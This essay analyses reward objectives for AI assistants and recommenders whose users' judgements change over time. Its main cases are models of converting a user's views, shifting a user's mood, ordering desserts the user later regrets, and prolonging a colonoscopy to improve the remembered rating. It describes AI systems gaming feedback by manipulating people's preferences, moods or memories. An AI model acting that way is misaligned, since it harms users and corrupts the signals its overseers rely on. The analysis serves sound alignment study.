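As $K$ grows, both shortfalls grow without limit, and no plan in between does tolerably well by both standards. When $K$ is 10, a single step of influence brings the real-time total down to −110 or lower, and a plan without any influence earns nothing at the end. In Derek's case, the system can at least compromise by making him a poet for fewer steps. Each step removed avoids a loss of 10 points from averse Derek and gives up $p$ points from ambitious Derek, although it is disputable whether points from different selves can be compared at all.

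With $K = 10$ and $M = 200$, constant influence is also the best real-time plan when the horizon is 22 steps or longer, as it was for Bob at three steps or longer. For the two objectives to have different best plans at these longer horizons, the natural self has to object more strongly.

The table only changes the units. $M$ and $K$ grow together in it, so if every rating is 100 times larger, so is every shortfall, and nothing about the person is different. But $M$ can also grow while $K$ stays at 10. The final-reward gain from influence then remains 100, while the real-time loss is $M - 90$, which has no limit. Raising $K$ alone does not make the final-reward loss from the best real-time plan unlimited, because influence would eventually become the best plan in real time too. The example of a person who regrets things shows that this loss can also be arbitrarily large.

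### Regret without influence

A man is on a ten-night cruise, and his assistant can order him dessert each night. During the cruise, he rates each night +1 if he has dessert and 0 if he doesn't. Whatever the assistant does, he comes home in a sober frame of mind and then rates each night with dessert −100 and each night without it 0.

The best real-time plan is to order dessert every night, which scores 10 in real time and −1,000 in the final evaluation. Never ordering dessert scores 0 on both. If the man's regret were −10,000 per dessert, the best real-time plan would still be the same and score 10, but its final score would be −100,000. His enjoyment stays the same, so this is more than a change of units.

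The assistant does not influence him in Carroll and colleagues' sense, so even their rule against any influence permits every policy here. An assistant that optimizes real-time evaluation under that rule still orders ten desserts. Kanwal and Tran's caps on preference change would not prevent this either, though their separate condition about what the person finally prefers could.

Reversing the signs produces the opposite case. A swimmer rates each of ten cold morning sessions −100 at the time and +1 afterwards. As before, the number of sessions her scheduling assistant books doesn't affect how she judges each one. Ten sessions score −1,000 in real time and 10 at the end, so an assistant that maximizes the final evaluation books all ten.

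Carroll and colleagues describe their examples as proofs that failures exist, and these models serve the same purpose. The models show how far apart the two standards can be, but not how often people regret a dessert a hundred times as much as they enjoyed it.

### How large the shortfall can be

An exact relation connects the two shortfalls. Let $\pi_R$ be the best real-time plan and $\pi_F$ the best final-reward plan, and write $U_{\text{RT}}(\pi)$ and $U_{\text{FR}}(\pi)$ for the expected totals of a plan $\pi$. Rearranging the terms gives

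$$\begin{aligned}
&[U_{\text{RT}}(\pi_R) - U_{\text{RT}}(\pi_F)] + [U_{\text{FR}}(\pi_F) - U_{\text{FR}}(\pi_R)] \\
&\quad = [U_{\text{FR}}(\pi_F) - U_{\text{RT}}(\pi_F)] - [U_{\text{FR}}(\pi_R) - U_{\text{RT}}(\pi_R)].
\end{aligned}$$

The first line adds up what each plan loses by the other's standard. The second line contains only the differences between each plan's final and real-time totals. For the language learner, giving the course loses 2 in real time, and cancelling it loses 9 at the end. The sum, 11, is also the difference between the course's two totals, −2 and 9.

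The choice of objective matters a great deal only for people whose judgements change a lot, so a designer can bound the shortfalls by bounding that change. If a person's rating of a step at the time and their rating of it at the end never differ by more than $\delta$, then the two totals for any plan differ by at most $\delta H$, and the two shortfalls add up to at most $2\delta H$. For someone whose ratings drift by no more than half a point, the combined shortfall is at most one point per step.

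Rating forms usually have a fixed range, which also limits the shortfall. If every rating lies between $-B$ and $B$, every total lies between $-BH$ and $BH$, so no plan can fall short of another by more than $2BH$. The cruise passenger reaches this limit if he ends up giving $-B$ to each dessert and $B$ to each night without one. Ten desserts then score $-10B$ at the end, against $10B$ for none, which is a shortfall of 100 points on a scale from −5 to 5. The plan that is best by his ratings at the time is then the worst possible plan by his final ratings. If he instead gives 0 to each night without dessert, the shortfall is half as large.

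The variation on Bob's feed produces much smaller shortfalls on a fixed rating scale. $M$ cannot exceed $B$, the largest rating for a single step, so with $M = 2HK$ the largest possible $K$ is $B/(2H)$. For $B = 100$ and ten steps, $K$ is at most 5, which gives shortfalls of 50 at the end and 55 in real time. Over a thousand steps they are still about 50 each. Other choices of $M$ and $K$ can raise them, but over ten or more steps neither can be much above $B$.

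This is because when the system converts a person at once and keeps them converted, as with Bob, only the first step gets two different ratings. Derek and the cruise passenger spend nearly all their steps in a state of mind that disappears before the verdict, so their shortfalls can grow with the length of the interaction. On a bounded scale, long stretches of dislike or enjoyment that the last self does not share can therefore cause a larger shortfall than a single sudden conversion.

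The end-state objective ignores even more of what happens along the way. In the simplified model, doing nothing and releasing Derek at the last step both leave him ambitious and not a poet, so they get the same end-state score, even though he is unhappy for nine steps before his release. If he also came away with a published book that raised his rating of the final situation by 1, making him a poet would be the best plan, however miserable each step had been.

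## A person whose judgements all agree: comparing scores between moments

Bob, Derek and the cruise passenger each have selves that disagree, so every objective has to put one self's judgement above another's. Carroll and colleagues also give a model in which the selves agree about everything the system can do. The real-time objective still rewards the system for doing what all the selves oppose, because one self gives higher scores than the others.

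An example makes the formal model easier to follow. Suppose Nina works from home, and every hour her assistant either plays cheerful music or leaves her in quiet. An hour of music puts her in a bright mood for the next hour, and an hour of quiet puts her in a flat one. She starts the day in a flat mood.

| | Quiet | Music |
|---|---|---|
| Nina in a flat mood | 5 | 0 |
| Nina in a bright mood | 25 | 20 |

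Nina prefers quiet by 5 points in either mood. Ten hours of quiet is therefore the best plan by her judgement in both moods, and the problem is not normatively ambiguous. The only difference is that she rates everything 20 points higher when she is in a bright mood.

Ten hours of quiet gets a real-time total of 50. The plan with the highest real-time total plays music for nine hours and stops for the last. Nina gives 0 to the first hour, 20 to each of the next eight and 25 to the final, quiet hour, for a total of 185.

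Carroll and colleagues do not work out the final-reward objective for this model, but the calculation is short. The best plan under this objective is nine hours of quiet followed by one of music. The music puts Nina in a bright mood, in which she scores more generously, just before the final evaluation. She then gives 25 to each quiet hour and 20 to the music, for a total of 245, compared with 50.

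| Plan over ten hours | Real-time total | Final-reward total | Flat Nina rates every hour | Bright Nina rates every hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet throughout | 50 | 50 | 50 | 250 |
| Nine hours of music, then quiet | 185 | 5 | 5 | 205 |
| Nine hours of quiet, then music | 45 | 245 | 45 | 245 |
| Music throughout | 180 | 200 | 0 | 200 |

In the mood in which Nina gives 245, she would have given a day of quiet 250. The final-reward objective never uses that score, because a day of quiet leaves her flat, and in that mood she gives it 50. Judged from either mood, the best final-reward plan leaves her 5 points worse off and the best real-time plan leaves her 45 points worse off, so the objective with the larger reported gain harms her less here.

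Final evaluation also favours music at a much smaller difference in ratings than real-time evaluation does. Suppose bright Nina's ratings are $c$ points higher than flat Nina's, instead of 20. An hour of music lowers that hour's rating by 5 and raises the next hour's by $c$, so real-time evaluation favours music when $c > 5$. Under final evaluation, a single hour of music at the end lowers one rating by 5 and raises all $H$ ratings by $c$, so music is favoured when $c > 5/H$. That threshold is half a point over ten hours and a twentieth of a point over a hundred.

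### What the two sums take for granted

Real-time evaluation has to treat an hour of music that bright Nina rates 20 as better than an hour of quiet that flat Nina rates 5, although neither Nina has compared the two. It also has to treat the value of the day as the sum of the values of its hours.

Final evaluation scores every hour of a day on the scale Nina has at the end of it, so the hours can be added up without comparing scores between moods. Choosing between days that end in different moods does require that comparison. If the last hour had to be quiet, Nina would judge every plan in her flat mood, and the assistant would do best to leave her in quiet all day. The same requirement would not change the best plan under real-time evaluation, which already ends with a quiet hour.

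Both objectives add up scores across steps, but philosophers dispute whether the value of a life can be added up this way. *Well-Being and Time* compares a life that improves from a deprived childhood to a contented old age with one that goes the other way. It argues that equal totals of momentary well-being would not show the two lives to be equally good. Addition also requires that it make sense to assign a level of well-being to each time separately, which *The (Im)possibility of Prudence* lists as one of the preconditions for weighing one stage of a person against another. Carroll and colleagues accept addition for all eight of their objectives and try to stay neutral on whether scores from different selves are comparable. Whether people add up the moments when they later judge an experience is a separate, empirical question, and studies of painful medical procedures provide evidence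 on it.

### The case for the music

A defender of real-time evaluation can accept all of this and still recommend the music. If the scores are right, an hour Nina spends at 20 is better for her than an hour at 5, whatever she thinks of the music.

Bykvist (2022), in *Wellbeing and Changing Attitudes Across Time*, defends a similar verdict about the periods of a life. In one of his cases, a person's attitudes to two periods are as follows:

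| | First period | Second period |
|---|---|---|
| Attitude during the first period | −2 | −4 |
| Attitude during the second period | 4 | 2 |

Nina prefers the first period at both times, but Bykvist holds that the second is better for her because she likes it while living it, whereas she disliked the first while living it. On his view, only the scores on the diagonal, −2 for the first period and 2 for the second, count towards how well each period goes. He adds that letting the two selves decide by agreement can produce a circle among three periods, with the first better than the second, the second better than the third and the third better than the first. That objection doesn't apply to Nina's case, because a ranking shared by every self cannot be circular.

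An earlier argument of his is more damaging to the appeal to agreement. In *Prudence for changing selves*, Bykvist (2006) considers someone who would prefer being single if she married and being married if she stayed single. He argues that only her feelings about a life while she is leading it count, not those she would have had about it if she had never led it. Nina is never in her bright mood on a day of unbroken quiet, so the 250 she gives that day when bright would not count either. That would leave only one mood's score for the day, with no second score to agree with it.

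The position of zero can strengthen the defence further. Subtracting 10 points from every rating in both moods changes no comparison between ten-hour plans. Flat Nina now gives −5 to quiet and −10 to music, and bright Nina gives 15 and 10. She still prefers quiet in both moods, but a quiet day now consists entirely of hours she dislikes, while she enjoys a day of music from the second hour onward. Bykvist, in *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, warns that any theory in which preferences determine what is better for us and desires determine what is good for us risks incoherence. On these numbers, such a theory would imply that the quiet day is better than the musical day, even though the quiet day is bad and the musical day is mostly good.

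Bykvist only partly supports real-time evaluation, however. In the 2022 paper he assumes that the person is equally rational, informed and autonomous at all times, and that the strengths of her attitudes can be compared. Either assumption may fail if an AI system has been influencing her mood. He also rejects the view that momentary scores determine how good a whole life is, because people want things to happen in a certain order and care about projects that mature later.

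*Utilitarianism and the replaceability of desires and attachments*, a forum post, tests the defence with a hypothetical pill that would replace a person's goals, career and loved ones but raise their lifetime experienced well-being. If experienced well-being is all that matters, they should take it. The post argues that taking it could be worse for them if they prefer to honour the attachments they have. People can be wrong about what is good for them, but refusing to have their desires replaced, if it is a mistake at all, is a different one from overlooking a desire they will have.

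Carroll and colleagues take a similar view of their own model. They consider whether the system should shift the person towards higher reward, and argue that when her selves agree, it should respect her autonomy to make such comparisons. If she thought the brighter mood was worth the music, her ratings ought to reflect that. They also propose a rule requiring every self to approve what the system does, which avoids the need to put the selves' scores on a common scale.

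Their answer depends on what Nina was rating. If she rated only the music and the quiet themselves, her selves agree about sounds but haven't judged moods. Flat Nina might well put up with the music for the sake of the mood. The model has no separate place for that wish or for Derek's conditional ambition, so her ratings reflect the wish only if she happened to consider it when she rated the music.

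### Whether ratings can supply a common scale

The defence begins with "if the scores are right", and the usual ways of learning scores do not establish that. Many reward models start from choices between two options and assume the Bradley-Terry rule, under which the chance of choosing quiet over music depends only on the difference in reward:

$$P(\text{quiet}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(R(\text{quiet}) - R(\text{music}))}}$$

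The difference is 5 in both moods, so Nina chooses quiet about 99.3 per cent of the time in both. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) notes that this kind of data determines a reward function only up to an added constant. A program that fits each mood separately could therefore report 25 and 20 for bright Nina, or 5 and 0, with equal accuracy. With the second pair, quiet all day scores highest under both objectives.

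Richer questions help somewhat. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) proves that choices between stretches of behaviour can determine a reward function, except on transitions that cannot happen, if the choices contain the right kind of noise. In a choice between one quiet hour and two, the extra hour would be worth 25 to bright Nina and only 5 to flat Nina, so in principle their choices would reveal the offset. But the unit of measurement then depends on the noise. If people always chose the better option, multiplying all their rewards by the same positive number would not change any of their choices.

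The unit matters as much as the offset. If bright Nina's ratings were three times flat Nina's, at 15 and 0, alternating music and quiet would earn 75 in real time against 50 for quiet. Putting the two moods on one scale requires assuming that Nina chooses with the same care in both. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) shows how much the inferred rewards depend on such assumptions. In its model, the log-odds of a choice equal a default leaning plus the difference in reward multiplied by the person's attention. For any rewards and any levels of attention, some set of default leanings reproduces the choices exactly, so more choices of the same kind do not narrow down the possible rewards.

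*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* addresses this problem by adding labels that place single responses relative to two fixed thresholds, which for Nina might be "acceptable" and "excellent". The labels would put her moods on one scale if she meant the same by "acceptable" in both, but they could be identical whether the music made her happier or made her a more lenient marker. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues that comparisons between people need a moral justification that utility theory alone cannot provide, and that one person's preferences may not be clearly comparable across time either.

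A designer could impose a scale by giving each self's worst option 0 and its best option 1. Nina's two moods then have identical ratings, so the incentive to play music disappears. The incentive to convert Bob disappears too. For any horizon $H$, constant conspiracy content would score $H-1$ under real-time evaluation, compared with $H$ for inaction, and the two would tie under final evaluation. The incentive in Bob's feed thus depends on how his selves' numbers compare, as well as on what each self wants. The rule's drawback is clear if an unpleasant daily pill that relieves depression replaces the music. The pill makes every hour 20 points better, but rescaling removes that improvement from the ratings.

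### Selves who score to win

A common scale also requires that a person's selves not rate strategically, and Bob's two selves might. Over ten steps, natural Bob can block his conversion by lowering his rating of an exposure from −100 to −801, which reduces the total for constant influence to 99, just below the 100 for inaction. Influenced Bob can put constant influence ahead again by raising his own rating from 100 to 101. Natural Bob can answer with −810, influenced Bob with 102, and so on without end.

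A fixed rating scale would limit how far each Bob could exaggerate. If both gave only the extreme ratings, $-B$ or $B$, inaction would earn $10B$ and constant influence $8B$, so the original self would win. The ratings would still not measure how strongly each self cares.

Nina's selves want the same thing, so they have no reason to compete through their ratings. Bright Nina could protect them both by marking everything 20 points lower, but she would have to know how the assistant uses her ratings. If she really is happier, the lower marks would also be false.

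### Putting the state of mind into the state

Someone used to standard reinforcement learning may suspect that the difficulty arises because the description of Nina's situation omits her mood. If the mood is included, one fixed reward function can assign 5, 0, 25 and 20 to the four combinations of mood and action, and there no longer seem to be separate selves to compare.

That function gives 185 to nine hours of music followed by quiet, because it is the real-time objective in another notation. It scores music in a bright mood above quiet in a flat one, so it builds in the comparison Nina never made. It also ignores her mood at the end of each hour, a choice that Carroll and colleagues call arbitrary. If the ratings depended on that mood instead, quiet would always earn 5 and music always 20, and the best plan would be music all day, for a total of 200. If the function always used the ratings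 Nina gives in a flat mood, the best plan would be quiet all day. All three are fixed reward functions over the same states.

Final evaluation scores every hour by the last mood, so the state must record what the assistant played in each hour as well as the current mood. If the state stores the whole history, as in Carroll and colleagues' general construction, the reward could be 245 for nine hours of quiet and one of music, and 50 for a quiet day. It could equally be 45 and 50, which are flat Nina's totals for the same two days.

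Kanwal and Tran's model tracks changing preferences and beliefs, but they still have to specify separately what the system should improve. They choose the person's true experienced well-being over the whole interaction, which the system can only estimate.

Requiring a plan to stay consistent over time does not avoid the choice either. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (2023) cites a known result that this requirement, together with some mild axioms, lets the first period's preferences determine the plan for all later periods. Nina would get a quiet day, which both her selves want. Derek's first self is the ambitious one, so the assistant would keep him a poet for as long as it could.

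## Painful medical procedures: felt moments against the later verdict

Real-time and final evaluations can disagree even when a person's tastes stay the same, because people do not judge a past experience by adding up its moments. The clearest evidence comes from studies of pain. Patients do not come to like pain within an hour, so a change of taste is unlikely to explain a difference between their reports during a procedure and their judgment of it afterwards.

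Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin (1997), in *Back to Bentham?*, distinguish two ways of measuring how an experience felt. Instant utility is how good or bad a moment feels, as the person reports it at the time. Remembered utility is the person's later evaluation of the whole episode. To show why memory can be a poor guide, they describe a man with severe amnesia who owns two toasters, one of which shocks him whenever he uses it. He forgets the shock every time, so each morning he is indifferent between the toasters.

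### Ninety seconds of cold water

People with normal memories can also choose the more painful option. In *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less*, Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues (1993) put 32 male students through two trials. In the short trial, each student held one hand in 14°C water for 60 seconds. In the long trial, he did the same with the other hand, then kept it in the water for another 30 seconds while the water warmed by about one degree, which was still unpleasant. The students rated their discomfort throughout on a scale from 0 to 14. They expected a third trial and could choose which of the first two to repeat.

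At 60 seconds the average discomfort ratings were almost the same, 8.4 in the short trial and 8.3 in the long one, so the long trial contained all the pain of the short trial plus half a minute more. Even so, 22 of the 32 students chose to repeat the long trial. Among the 21 whose discomfort fell by at least two points as the water warmed, 17 chose the long trial, while the other 11 students split almost evenly. In a replication without the real-time ratings, 24 of 37 people chose the long trial, so rating the pain had not produced the effect.

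Six students thought the long trial was the shorter one, and nine noticed no difference. One student, after comparing the durations, muttered, "The choice I made doesn't seem to make much sense." The students' choices correlated only weakly with which trial they thought had lasted longer (0.16), but strongly with which they remembered as less uncomfortable (0.80). Most also said, incorrectly, that the long trial had been less cold at its coldest.

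Kahneman and colleagues call the choice a mistake. They doubt that any of these students, offered a dry towel after 60 seconds, would have preferred to stay in the slowly warming water. People may keep making the mistake even after repeated experience. Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin describe an experiment in which people preferred ten seconds of loud noise followed by four seconds of quieter noise to the ten loud seconds alone, and kept doing so over ten choices.

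### Colonoscopy, measured minute by minute

Redelmeier and Kahneman (1996) looked for the same pattern in patients undergoing colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a flexible camera. The 154 patients reported their pain every 60 seconds and later rated the total pain they had experienced. The procedures lasted from 4 to 69 minutes. According to Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin, the later rating correlated at 0.67 with the average of the pain at the worst moment and in the final moments, and at only 0.03 with the length of the procedure.

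The first of these results, which psychologists call the peak-end rule, is that the later verdict on an episode roughly follows the average of how it felt at its most intense moment and at its end. The second, duration neglect, is that the length of the episode has little or no effect of its own.

Observers showed the same pattern. For 53 patients, someone else in the room estimated the pain each minute, and the average of that observer's worst and final estimates predicted what the patients said later (correlation 0.71). The doctors' judgments of whether a patient should have had more anaesthetic hardly depended on how long the procedure had taken. So a designer who distrusts patients' memories would not necessarily get a better final verdict from a professional who watched the procedure.

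That earlier study observed procedures without changing them. To test whether a milder ending causes a milder memory, Redelmeier, Katz and Kahneman (2003), in *Memories of colonoscopy*, ran a randomised trial with 682 outpatients. For about half of them, the doctor finished the examination but left the tip of the instrument in the rectum for up to three minutes before removing it. This was uncomfortable but hurt less than what had come before. Staff opened the envelope containing each patient's assignment only at the final stage, so that it could not affect how they carried out the earlier stages, and they did not tell patients which ending they had.

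| | Standard ending | Extended ending |
|---|---|---|
| Worst pain (0 to 10) | 8.1 | 8.0 |
| Average pain (0 to 10) | 3.7 | 3.5 |
| Pain in the final three minutes (0 to 10) | 2.5 | 1.7 |
| Length in minutes | 26.8 | 27.6 |
| Later rating of total discomfort (0 to 10) | 4.9 | 4.4 |
| Returned for another colonoscopy | 48% | 53% |

The half-point improvement in the later rating is unlikely to be due to chance, but the difference in return rates over a median of about five years could well be. That difference became statistically significant only after Redelmeier and colleagues adjusted for patients' history, their reason for the procedure and what the doctors found. Even then, the estimated increase in the odds of returning ranged from 2 to 96 per cent.

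The trial is also weaker evidence than the cold-water experiment that people prefer more pain to less. The extended group had better memories of the procedure, but it did not report more total pain. Average pain multiplied by length was about 97 for that group and 99 for the standard group. The extended ending added less than a minute on average, and ordinary variation between the groups was enough to mask the extra pain. The claim that each patient in the extended group had more pain than necessary is inferred from the design, since the doctor could have removed the instrument sooner.

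### How well the rule holds

In the same trial, average pain over the whole procedure predicted the later rating better (0.56) than the worst moment (0.44) or the final three minutes (0.33). The final three minutes predicted it no better than the first three (0.32), and duration again mattered little (0.10).

A meta-analysis by Alaybek, Dalal and colleagues (2022), *All's well that ends (and peaks) well?*, found much the same across 174 effect sizes from studies of many kinds of experience. The peak-end measure correlated with the later verdict at 0.58 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.49 to 0.66), so it accounts for about a third of the variation in verdicts. But the plain average of all the moments did about as well, and duration had essentially no effect. These results are better evidence that people leave out duration than that they attend only to the peak and the end.

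The wording of the question does not seem to explain duration neglect. In *Duration Neglect in Retrospective Evaluations of Affective Episodes*, Fredrickson and Kahneman (1993) showed people pleasant and unpleasant film clips, in versions of about 45 seconds and about two minutes. Viewers asked how much displeasure a clip caused might think the question was about its worst moment, so in a second study they had 96 people rank the clips by how much each would contribute to the overall experience of a future audience. Someone trying to spare that audience should prefer the short version of an amputation clip to the long one, but length had no effect on the rankings.

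The pattern has limits. Kahneman and colleagues expect duration to affect the later verdict when an episode lasts much longer or shorter than people expected. Most of the early experiments used short episodes in which people had nothing to do, and none mixed pleasure with pain. Mah and Bernstein (2019) found little evidence of the peak-end rule for small, simple pleasures in children or adults. A system that gives people small treats may therefore learn nothing from the order in which it gives them.

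### Three minutes or five

Suppose a patient's pain in successive minutes is 2, 5 and 8, and the examination is then complete. The doctor can remove the instrument at once or leave it in for two more minutes, which serve no medical purpose and bring pain of 4 and then 1. This extends an example that Kahneman and colleagues report from an earlier study, in which people judged another person's discomfort of 2, 5, 8 and 4 to be much less bad than 2, 5 and 8.

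| | 2, 5, 8 | 2, 5, 8, 4, 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Total pain | 15 | 20 |
| Average of worst and last minute | 8 | 4.5 |
| Average of all minutes | 5 | 4 |

If each point of pain counts as −1, the real-time objective gives −15 for stopping and −20 for continuing, so it favours stopping. If the final score is the patient's overall verdict and follows the peak-end rule, stopping scores −8 and continuing −4.5, so a system trained on that score would continue. It would also continue if the verdict followed the plain average. The result depends on patients leaving duration out of their verdict, which is the best-supported part of the psychology.

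If the patient rated every minute separately at the end, as the final-reward objective requires, and remembered each one accurately, the totals would again be −15 and −20, and the two objectives would agree. They disagree here because the patient gives a single rating for the whole procedure on the questionnaire. That rating is closer to an average than a sum, so a developer who treats it as a final-reward total unknowingly changes the objective.

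A system that controls the ending could exploit this much further. Suppose the pain stays at 1 while the instrument remains in place. Leaving it in until an hour has passed would raise the total pain to 75, but the peak-end score would still be 4.5 and the plain average would fall to 1.25. The peak-end score would therefore give the system no reason to stop, and the plain average would reward it for continuing. The peak-end score also wouldn't reward the system for shortening the worst part. A procedure with pain ratings of 2, 8, 8, 8, 8, 1 gets the same score as one with ratings of 2, 8, 1, although the total pain is 35 in the first and 11 in the second.

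Some ways of improving how a procedure ends are harmless. If the doctor could do the worst part first, the pain would run 8, 5, 2 instead of 2, 5, 8. The total would still be 15, but the peak-end score would fall from 8 to 5. Adding a painless minute of rest to the original order would lower the score to 4, as long as the patient thought of the rest as part of the procedure. Kahneman and colleagues similarly propose that relief in the room where the pain occurred will leave a better memory than an immediate move elsewhere. A designer could use the real-time total to rule out needless pain, and the later verdict only to choose between plans with the same total.

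Businesses have a reason to care more about how customers remember an experience than how it felt at the time. Laws of UX's *Peak-End Rule*, a guide for product designers, recommends attending closely to the final moments of a user's experience, and the design site UX Tigers explains that customers return because of their memories. Following this advice can benefit users too, since fixing an error before they leave improves both the experience and the memory. But a company that measures only repeat business can't tell whether it has improved the whole service or only the last minute.

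None of this requires the system to change what the patient wants. She dislikes pain before, during and after the procedure, so a check for shifts in her preferences would find none. A planned ending may still count as influence under the broad definition that Carroll and colleagues use, because her memory is part of her state of mind.

As a remedy, Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin suggest asking people separately how long an episode lasted and how bad it was on average. Multiplying the two answers in the example gives the real-time totals, 3 × 5 = 15 and 5 × 4 = 20. But 15 of the 32 students in the cold-water experiment did not realise that the long trial was longer, so it would be better to measure the duration with a clock.

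### Whether the sum is the right standard

To call the verdict on the five-minute procedure a mistake, one needs a standard for it to fall short of. Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin propose the sum of the moments, which they call total utility, and derive it from three axioms:

- adding a neutral period, neither pleasant nor unpleasant, does not change the value of an episode;
- making any moment feel better never makes the episode worse;
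- replacing one part of an experience with a better part makes the whole better.

They prove that these axioms hold exactly when one can rank episodes by

$$\int v(u(t))\,dt, \qquad v(0)=0,$$

where $u(t)$ is instant utility at time $t$ and $v$ is a function that never decreases. The function $v$ is there because a pain of 8 might be more than twice as bad as a pain of 4. Adding up the raw ratings, as the example does, assumes that equal steps on the pain scale are equally important.

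The strongest part of their argument needs only the first two axioms, which imply that adding pain cannot make an episode better, whatever the shape of $v$. The five-minute procedure is the three-minute procedure plus two minutes of pain, so it cannot be better. This conclusion doesn't require comparing a pain of 8 with a pain of 4, or one self's scale with another's. People also accept this standard themselves. According to Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin, everyone agrees that duration matters once someone points it out.

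The theory is harder to defend for longer stretches of life. David Velleman's *Well-Being and Time* (1991) denies that a life's value is the sum of its moments. Velleman, a philosopher, compares two lives that each include ten unhappy years of marriage. In the first, the marriage ends in divorce and a happy second marriage follows immediately. In the second, the couple stay together and become happy. He supposes that the person is equally well off at every moment of both lives, but thinks it reasonable to judge the second life better, because its bad years became the foundation of the couple's later happiness, while those in the first were wasted.

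Velleman thinks the value of a period depends on its place in the life story, not simply on how late it comes. He suspects that a politician offered ten years of success would hardly care whether they came in his thirties or his fifties, but would care whether they were the reward for a long struggle or the prelude to a collapse. He also argues that the values of moments might not add up to the value of the whole, because we judge how well off someone is at each moment from the standpoint of that moment, and values assessed in separate contexts need not sum. For example, a second egg roll is worth less to someone who has just eaten the first.

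The two sides disagree most directly about the third axiom, which implies that swapping one happy decade for another with the same amount of well-being leaves the whole life equally good. Velleman's example of the marriages is meant as a counterexample. Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin limit their claim to cases where someone has already decided to judge by pleasure and pain, and they say that people value other things too. *Back to Kahneman* questions whether the theory covers much even so. The theory requires a measure that captures everything relevant about how a moment feels, as well as episodes that don't depend on what happens before or after them, and the paper argues that such episodes may be hard to find.

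Other philosophers disagree with Velleman and judge a life by its moments. Hersch and Weltman (2022), in *A new well-being atomism*, hold that the value of a life depends only on the value of each of its moments, and offer an account of momentary well-being meant to capture what critics say such views leave out. A book chapter that shares Velleman's title, *Well-Being and Time*, argues that we should add up the good, subtract the bad, and count a life's story only where it affects experience. Those who think a life is better if it improves over time still have to explain why, a problem Dorsey (2015) addresses in *The Significance of a Life's Shape*.

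Who is right makes little difference to the colonoscopy's two extra minutes. Velleman's argument doesn't support adding them, because they contribute nothing to the examination and later events don't give them a purpose. He also accepts that bad times stay as bad as they were, whatever they lead to. His argument matters more for the examination itself. A painful colonoscopy that finds a growth early may involve the same amount of pain as one that the doctor has to abandon because the camera fails. A system that only added up how each minute felt would score them equally, and would score having no colonoscopy above either.

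### A wrong memory and a changed mind

Two patients could therefore give the five-minute procedure the same favourable rating for different reasons. One believes that it hurt less in total than stopping after three minutes would have, but her minute-by-minute ratings show that she is wrong. The other remembers the pain accurately, but has since learned that she is healthy and now thinks the examination was worth it. Her verdict could still be unwise, but the minute-by-minute ratings cannot refute it, because she is judging whether the examination was worth the pain, not how much it hurt.

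A designer could try to tell them apart by showing each patient her own record beside the record of a shorter procedure and asking her again. Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin mention unpublished experiments in which people who directly compared a long and a short episode, as hypothetical profiles, almost always chose the short one. Most people who judge such profiles one at a time make the error. For a system that learns from comparisons, it therefore matters whether people compare two records in front of them or two memories.

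Some of the students in the cold-water experiment knew which trial was longer and still chose it, so correcting false memories would not be enough. Kahneman and colleagues attribute the choice to attention, since the students did not use what they knew. The second question would therefore have to mention duration.

Some patients might see both records and still prefer the longer procedure, because a bad memory can be unpleasant for years and may put them off an examination that could save their lives. Kahneman and colleagues found no sign that their students had reasoned this way. But in the trial by Redelmeier and colleagues, among the patients least likely to come back, 43 per cent returned after the extended ending and 32 per cent after the standard one. A real-time total that ends when the patient leaves the hospital counts the extra discomfort but misses any benefit from a later screening,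 while one that covers the following ten years could include both.

Consent is harder to settle. Kahneman and colleagues expect that few patients would agree beforehand to extra pain in exchange for a better memory, but that most who had been through both versions would choose to repeat the longer one. Doctors usually give more weight to a choice based on experience, but here the experience itself misleads people. Kahneman and colleagues leave open which preference should have authority. The patients in the colonoscopy trial had at least agreed to take part in research, whereas a system that learned the effect from satisfaction scores could start prolonging procedures before anyone had asked a patient.

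## Recommender feeds: clicks against later judgement

The colonoscopy patients judged the procedure both minute by minute and afterwards. A video site or social media feed usually collects only the first kind of judgement, by recording during the session whether someone clicked on an item, how long they watched and whether they pressed "like". Engineers then train a recommender, the program that chooses the items, to get more of these signals.

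Carroll and colleagues argue that a recommender trained on such signals by reinforcement learning approximates the real-time objective. Suppose a woman watches cookery videos in January and has moved on to extreme diet videos by March. Her clicks in each month score that month's videos. Nobody asks her in March whether January's recommendations were good for her, or in January whether she wants to become someone who watches diet videos.

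A click on a headline measures what the reader expects of the article, because she has not read it yet. Watch time is a slightly better measure of the experience, because the viewer has seen at least part of the video by the time she stops.

The match with the real-time objective depends on several idealised assumptions. The first is that engagement measures how much the person wants an item. Designers of these recommenders generally decide that a click or a minute of viewing counts as reward, rather than having the system learn a reward function by asking people what they want.

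The match also needs the assumptions that apply to any ratings collected step by step, namely that the record reveals a person's state of mind, that people change according to the same rules, and that the training data is broad. Feeds keep long records of each person's behaviour, so Carroll and colleagues find the first assumption fairly plausible. But a woman who opens diet videos out of curiosity and one who opens them in distress may leave the same record. The training data often consists of old logs, or of simulated users fitted to those logs, so it may contain little about how people react to a new kind of feed.

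The last idealisation is that the recommender maximises the real-time objective over a whole sequence of steps. Carroll and colleagues wrote in 2024 that most deployed recommenders optimised only the response to the next item. Maximising one term of the sum at a time can lead to very different recommendations from maximising the whole sum.

### Clickbait at one step and at two

*Clicks can be Cheating* (Wang and Feng, 2020) describes how clicks can mislead a recommender. Users click on an item because of its attractive title or cover, find the content disappointing, and trust the system less. But the recommender learns from the click and shows such items more often.

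In Carroll and colleagues' model, clickbait turns a trusting reader into a disillusioned one. The numbers below are illustrative and based on the assumption that lost trust does not come back.

| | Ordinary news | Clickbait |
|---|---|---|
| Trusting reader | 6 | 8 |
| Disillusioned reader | 1 | 0 |

A recommender that looks only one item ahead shows a trusting reader clickbait, because the clickbait scores 8 and the alternative scores 6. With a longer horizon, it also has to count what she will give to later items.

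| Items planned ahead | Best total if clickbait comes first | Best total if news comes first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 6 |
| 2 | 9 | 14 |
| 3 | 10 | 20 |
| 10 | 17 | 62 |

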